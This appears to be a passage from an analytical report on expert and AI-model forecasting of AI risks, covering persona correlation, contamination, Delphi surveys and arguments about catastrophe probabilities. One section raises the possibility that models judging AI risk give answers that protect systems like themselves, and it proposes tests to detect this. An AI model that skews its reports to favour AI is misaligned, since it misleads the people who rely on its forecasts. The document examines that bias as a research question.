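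Organisers can catch some of these errors automatically. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.5% overall, but at 0.8% if AI improves quickly and 0.6% if it doesn't. At least one figure must be wrong, because the overall risk has to lie between the other two. But a set of forecasts can pass this check and still be far too high or too low.

### Five personas, one model

Giving a model five job descriptions doesn't provide five independent opinions. If the errors of *n* experts all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent experts would:

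*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

With five experts and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 1.2.

In *Scalable Delphi*'s repeat of the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the size of the payment, but with both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, four of the five personas started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. A risk model that used this figure would count the 30% twice. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the personas' written reasons. After they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

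The obvious remedy is to use different models. In the first round of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Disagreement between models is therefore a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread within one panel, which can be small even when models disagree widely.

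Even models from different companies can share an error. For one hacking problem, both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave criminals a much higher chance of success than either human group did. The human experts had noticed that the problem's recorded solving time made it look harder than it was, and the models may have relied on that time. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Human experts share errors too, and many of their forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but a human panel can at least include people with very different training and experience.

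### Could the models have seen the answers?

In *back-tests*, researchers ask a model about past events and try to hide everything published since. Later information often leaks in, and this contamination is a serious problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore casts doubt on claims of superhuman accuracy based on back-tests.

The objection that the models may have seen the answers in training is weaker for the other evidence. The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench use questions about future events, so the results can't be in the training data. SaferAI's hacking study, published in March 2025, and two of the three security benchmarks came out after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended. The ice-sheet study is older, and the models could have been trained on it. But for 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists'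 120, so they evidently weren't copying that answer.

Models can't have seen the outcomes of catastrophes that haven't happened, but the text they learn from includes many people's estimates of AI risk, and AIRO's 6% may partly reflect those estimates. Human experts who follow the debate may be influenced in the same way. Organisers could ask for the reasons behind each estimate and check how much the estimate changes when they remove or replace the evidence in the briefing.

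### Questions that never resolve

A forecaster who is good at predicting elections and interest rates may not be good at predicting the end of civilisation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike most forecasts policy makers use, don't come from a validated model or method. The argument was originally about human forecasts, but it applies equally to AIRO.

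Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't help much in judging forecasts of its risk. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so that outcome would barely help distinguish an accurate forecast of 1% from a mistaken one of 0.01%. Among people, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no relation to estimates of risk by 2100.

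The best reply, from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), is that smaller losses can be observed and may be evidence about larger ones. AIRO also forecasts less extreme harm from cyberattacks, epidemics and AI systems that act against people's intentions. If its models' forecasts for billion-dollar losses are consistently too low, readers would have reason to distrust their figures for much larger ones. Accurate forecasts would be less informative, because a worldwide catastrophe might have quite different causes from a billion-dollar cyberattack.

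Even on questions that do resolve, AI forecasters are better at some subjects than others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles improved models' forecasts in some areas and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. AI forecasters may be particularly bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI has since announced a solution, which is still unconfirmed. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI improves could also underestimate its risks.

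### Models judging systems like themselves

AIRO asks models made by OpenAI and Anthropic about the dangers of AI, including that AI systems will take power from people. These companies decide how to train their models to discuss such subjects, and they benefit if AI looks safe. A model might also have learned to give answers that protect systems like itself.

The results so far don't show a consistent bias in that direction. AIRO's models estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at three times the LEAP experts' figure. In the ransomware scenario, though, SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower estimates of the risk added by AI than the human experts did. Neither comparison can show whether the models are biased, because nobody knows the true risks.

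Questions about less serious AI incidents would be a better test, since they do have answers. Researchers could ask each model about incidents involving its own developer's systems and those of other companies. Forecasts that were too low mainly for the model's own developer would be evidence of bias. But the test could miss a bias in favour of AI in general if all the models shared it, so the organisers would still need human forecasters to answer the same questions.

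## For which questions is general expert judgement still informative?

Before organisers recruit a panel of people or language models, they should check whether a test would answer their question better. That depends on whether a good test exists, whether the system exists yet, and whether anyone will ever learn the answer.

| Question | Is there a good test? | Does the system exist? | Will anyone learn the answer? | What should lead |
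|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a named model answer German science questions correctly? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days | The test |
| Can a robot on sale today help a frail person out of bed as well as a nurse can? | Not yet | Yes | Yes, if someone arranges a trial | Nurses who watch it work |
| What will the best score on a given benchmark be in a year? | Yes | No | Yes, in a year | The trend in past scores |
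| How much would a model that solves a certain hacking problem help criminals? | For the problem, but not for the crime | Perhaps | In part, from trials and incidents | Tests for what the model can do, experts for what would follow |
| Will AI cause a worldwide catastrophe by 2100? | No | No | Not in time to be useful | Experts' reasons, with the range of their estimates |

When a good test of an existing system is available, experts' guesses about the score add very little, as the OECD recognised when it gave test results a larger role in its ratings. When experts forecast benchmark scores, the test exists but the system does not yet. Most of the recent forecasts were too low, so experts should start from the trend in past scores. If they depart from it, they should give a specific reason, such as faulty questions that no system could legitimately get right.

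A question can also move from one row to another. Until researchers ran the novice biology trial, people could only guess how much chatbots would help beginners in a laboratory. The trial replaced some of those guesses with results, but experts still have to judge what later models could do and how real attackers would behave.

### What can experts add to a test?

Much physical and social work has no good test, because it is hard to write an answer key for comforting a patient or calming an angry customer. People who do such work can still watch a system do it and judge how well it did, which is much stronger evidence than their opinion of a system they have never seen.

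Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, explain that experts may have an advantage because they have information that others lack, understand the causes at work, or are good at extrapolating from the past. These advantages are all weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. A nurse knows what goes wrong when someone lifts a patient badly, but this knowledge doesn't help her predict how quickly robots will improve.

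Experts can also notice what a measurement leaves out. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did, so using them to count AI's contributions would produce too low a number. They also expect that, as AI becomes a routine part of attacks, it will get harder to find out how often people succeed without it. Researchers may then need to recruit people for trials to get that figure.

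Experts can also name the obstacles between a capability and its effect. In the hacking workshop, Group B pointed to messy networks and unskilled criminals. Such a list is useful even if the group's percentages were wrong, because researchers can check each obstacle separately.

Organisers can ask experts what would happen if an AI system that doesn't exist yet were built. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its study of biological risk, so when AI matched virologists earlier than expected, policy makers had an estimate to start from and didn't have to wait for a new panel.

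### Choosing what to test next

Researchers can't test everything, and experts can help them decide what to test first. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many expert elicitations on climate change, uses cards for this. As Morgan explains in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, each card names one factor that might affect the quantity being estimated. The expert sorts the cards by how strongly each factor affects the quantity, then sorts them again by how much each adds to the uncertainty about it.

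Ranking the steps of an attack by their influence on expected damage can give a different order from ranking them by how much uncertainty they add to the damage estimate. Suppose a cyberattack has two steps, and doubling the chance of success at either one would double the expected damage, so both have the same influence. Experts' estimates of the chance of success run from 40% to 50% for the first step and from 10% to 60% for the second. The highest damage estimate is then 1.25 times the lowest if only the first step's estimate varies, and six times the lowest if only the second's does. If tests of the two steps cost the same, researchers should begin with the second.

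Environmental health researchers already use experts to set priorities. *We're only in it for the knowledge* describes how the HENVINET project consulted experts to find gaps in knowledge about four environmental health topics. In Belgium, researchers wanted independent experts to assess nine candidate locations for a study of pollutants in people's bodies. According to *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots*, the project's own natural scientists pushed to judge the health and research aspects themselves, and were allowed to after "intense debate". Professional AI evaluators may be just as reluctant to let outsiders choose their tests, although outsiders are more likely to suggest something new.

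### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Many policy questions about AI have no adequate test. In late 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over the next five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published the results in June as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, they received charts of the experts' answers and the reasons behind them.

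To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people whom they had listed themselves or other experts had recommended, and 163 took part. The other participants apparently came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters.

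For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

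| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With new safeguards, five still did, and all 24 averaged at least 5%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they use a broad definition of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies, and treating that loss as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. Forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for events that kill about 800 million people, so the two sets of figures can both be right.

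The figures also don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, as Saeri and colleagues warn. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the risks in the table overlapped completely, so that the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, the highest single figure in the table.

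We can't tell from *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) how much its probabilities would change if they covered every source of harm and not just AI, which a reader asked under Slattery's post about the study. This matters because an expert could expect enormous losses from cyberattacks without thinking that AI will add much to them. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the organisers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot.

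As with the AI Impacts surveys, experts who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work.

The difference between the two scenarios may be more informative than either set of percentages, since an expert who exaggerates will probably exaggerate in both. With safeguards, the experts' estimate for unsafe competition fell by more than half, but their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by only about 43%. Competition started lower, so the gap can't be due to higher starting points, which Saeri and colleagues suggest may explain why some risks fell further. The experts seem to think that sensible policy can do more to reduce the risk from competition than the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. However, the organisers deliberately left the safeguards vague, so one expert may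 have pictured an international treaty and another a voluntary code.

### What does agreement show when nobody knows the answer?

Some of these forecasts will have a clear outcome by the end of 2030, but policy makers must decide whether to trust them before then. They can look at how far the experts agree, which Rae and Alexander call a prerequisite for accuracy. If two estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of *k*, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of √*k* or more. With estimates of 1% and 9%, for example, at least one is wrong by a factor of three or more.

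The amount by which experts disagree therefore gives only a minimum for their error, because even experts who agree may all have made the same mistake. Morgan shows that for more than two decades of the twentieth century, the range that physicists recommended for the speed of light did not include the value accepted today. Those physicists had far better measurements than anyone has for the risks of AI.

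Agreement among experts is more informative when they relied on different evidence, for the same reason that asking five personas on one model can be little more informative than asking one persona.

It also matters what the experts agree about. The Delphi panel rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. The organisers declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap may come from the scale, since experts couldn't choose a rating above "extremely".

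The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible. Better data could prove them wrong about who is vulnerable. But responsibility is partly about who ought to act, so their agreement on it mainly shows that they share certain values.

### Are experts unsure, or do they disagree?

A wide range of forecasts can mean that each expert is unsure or that confident experts contradict each other. Organisers can separate the two with a standard result from statistics:

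*total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' averages*

Suppose a panel forecasts the share of working hours in which people will use AI. Half the experts expect 10% and half expect 30%, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average variance of the individual forecasts is 5² = 25, and the variance between their means is 10² = 100, so disagreement accounts for 100 of the total of 125, or 80%. If every expert instead expected 20%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the average forecast and the total variance would be the same, but none of the variance would come from disagreement.

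Organisers can ask each half of the first panel what evidence would change their minds, and then look for that evidence. The experts on the second panel have no dispute to settle, so only new research or time will help.

LEAP's panel is almost exactly midway between these extremes. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in its forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. The split depends on how the researchers turned each person's answers into a full distribution, but it suggests that if discussion brought all the experts to the panel's average without changing their own uncertainty, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would shrink by only about 30%.

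The experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

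Experts' reasons for disagreeing can be more useful than the numbers they give. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the research and tells the expert when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, perhaps because of how the group that published it calibrates its instruments, and the organisers then know what to check. Official summaries can hide such objections. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents suggest.

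### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Some researchers who value expert forecasts of AI progress, including Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the LEAP study, still think governments should ignore experts' estimates of extinction risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a government has to justify its policies to the people they burden, so it needs to explain where its probabilities come from. Car insurers can point to past accidents, and astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable history and no tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as guesses.

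The guesses also vary widely. In the Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of argument. The top of that range is 48 times the bottom, so at least one end must be wrong by a factor of about seven (the square root of 48) or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show which forecaster to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events. On those, the second forecaster's logarithmic score is worse by roughly 0.01 on average, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0001. Because this is so small compared with random variation, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million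 forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and few of the questions are about unlikely events. Organisers could instead ask one forecaster about 300 independent, unlikely events. If she gives each a 1% chance and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If none does, she probably overestimates small risks. But this wouldn't show that she overestimates the risk from AI, which may have little in common with the other 300 events.

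Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. A belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, and someone who believes that can easily imagine the change being terrible. This could bias a whole panel, and averaging the panel's estimates wouldn't remove the bias.

Morgan warns more generally that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Many of AI's effects on work, politics and crime depend on such behaviour. He also rejects using expert elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. So organisers may most want expert judgement on questions where experts have the least basis for predictions.

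### Can governments do without an estimate?

The usual reply is that decisions rely on an estimate even if nobody states it. Suppose a safety rule costs *C* a year and would remove a fraction *r* of the yearly risk of a loss *L*. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above

*break-even risk = C / (r × L)*.

If the rule costs €1 billion and would halve the risk of losing €500 billion, it breaks even at a risk of 0.4%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, whether or not it has asked any experts.

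Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, partly because published probabilities let people track which forecasters are consistently accurate about AI progress. Officials who avoid numbers usually fall back on words, which can be even less clear. Morgan reports that members of a US scientific advisory committee differed by a factor of about 10,000 on the lowest probability they would call "likely". But numbers can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a head of the US Federal Trade Commission who called herself an optimist because she put the risk of an AI disaster at only 15%.

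The break-even figure helps to show which side is right in a particular case. If experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, all of them support the rule, so the government doesn't need to know which expert is right. The sceptics would have to show that even the lowest estimate is at least 2.5 times too high. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, they fall on both sides of the break-even figure, so the experts can't settle the matter.

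The case for relying on expert judgement is stronger when a decision can't wait, the outcome is close to something researchers can test, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Morgan himself thinks expert judgement is valuable when the research would take longer than the decision allows. The sceptics have a stronger case on human extinction by 2100, where experts' estimates vary most and nobody can learn from the outcome.

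Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of possible risk levels, even if the true risk is negligible. That is sensible, but somebody still has to say how wide the range is. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary.

A rule that companies must report serious AI incidents would be a small burden and produce useful information even if the risk of catastrophe is tiny, so the case for it hardly depends on how likely catastrophe is. A ban on releasing open models would be a large burden on many people. Estimates that range from 0.25% to 12% are a poor reason either to introduce such a ban or to rule it out for good.
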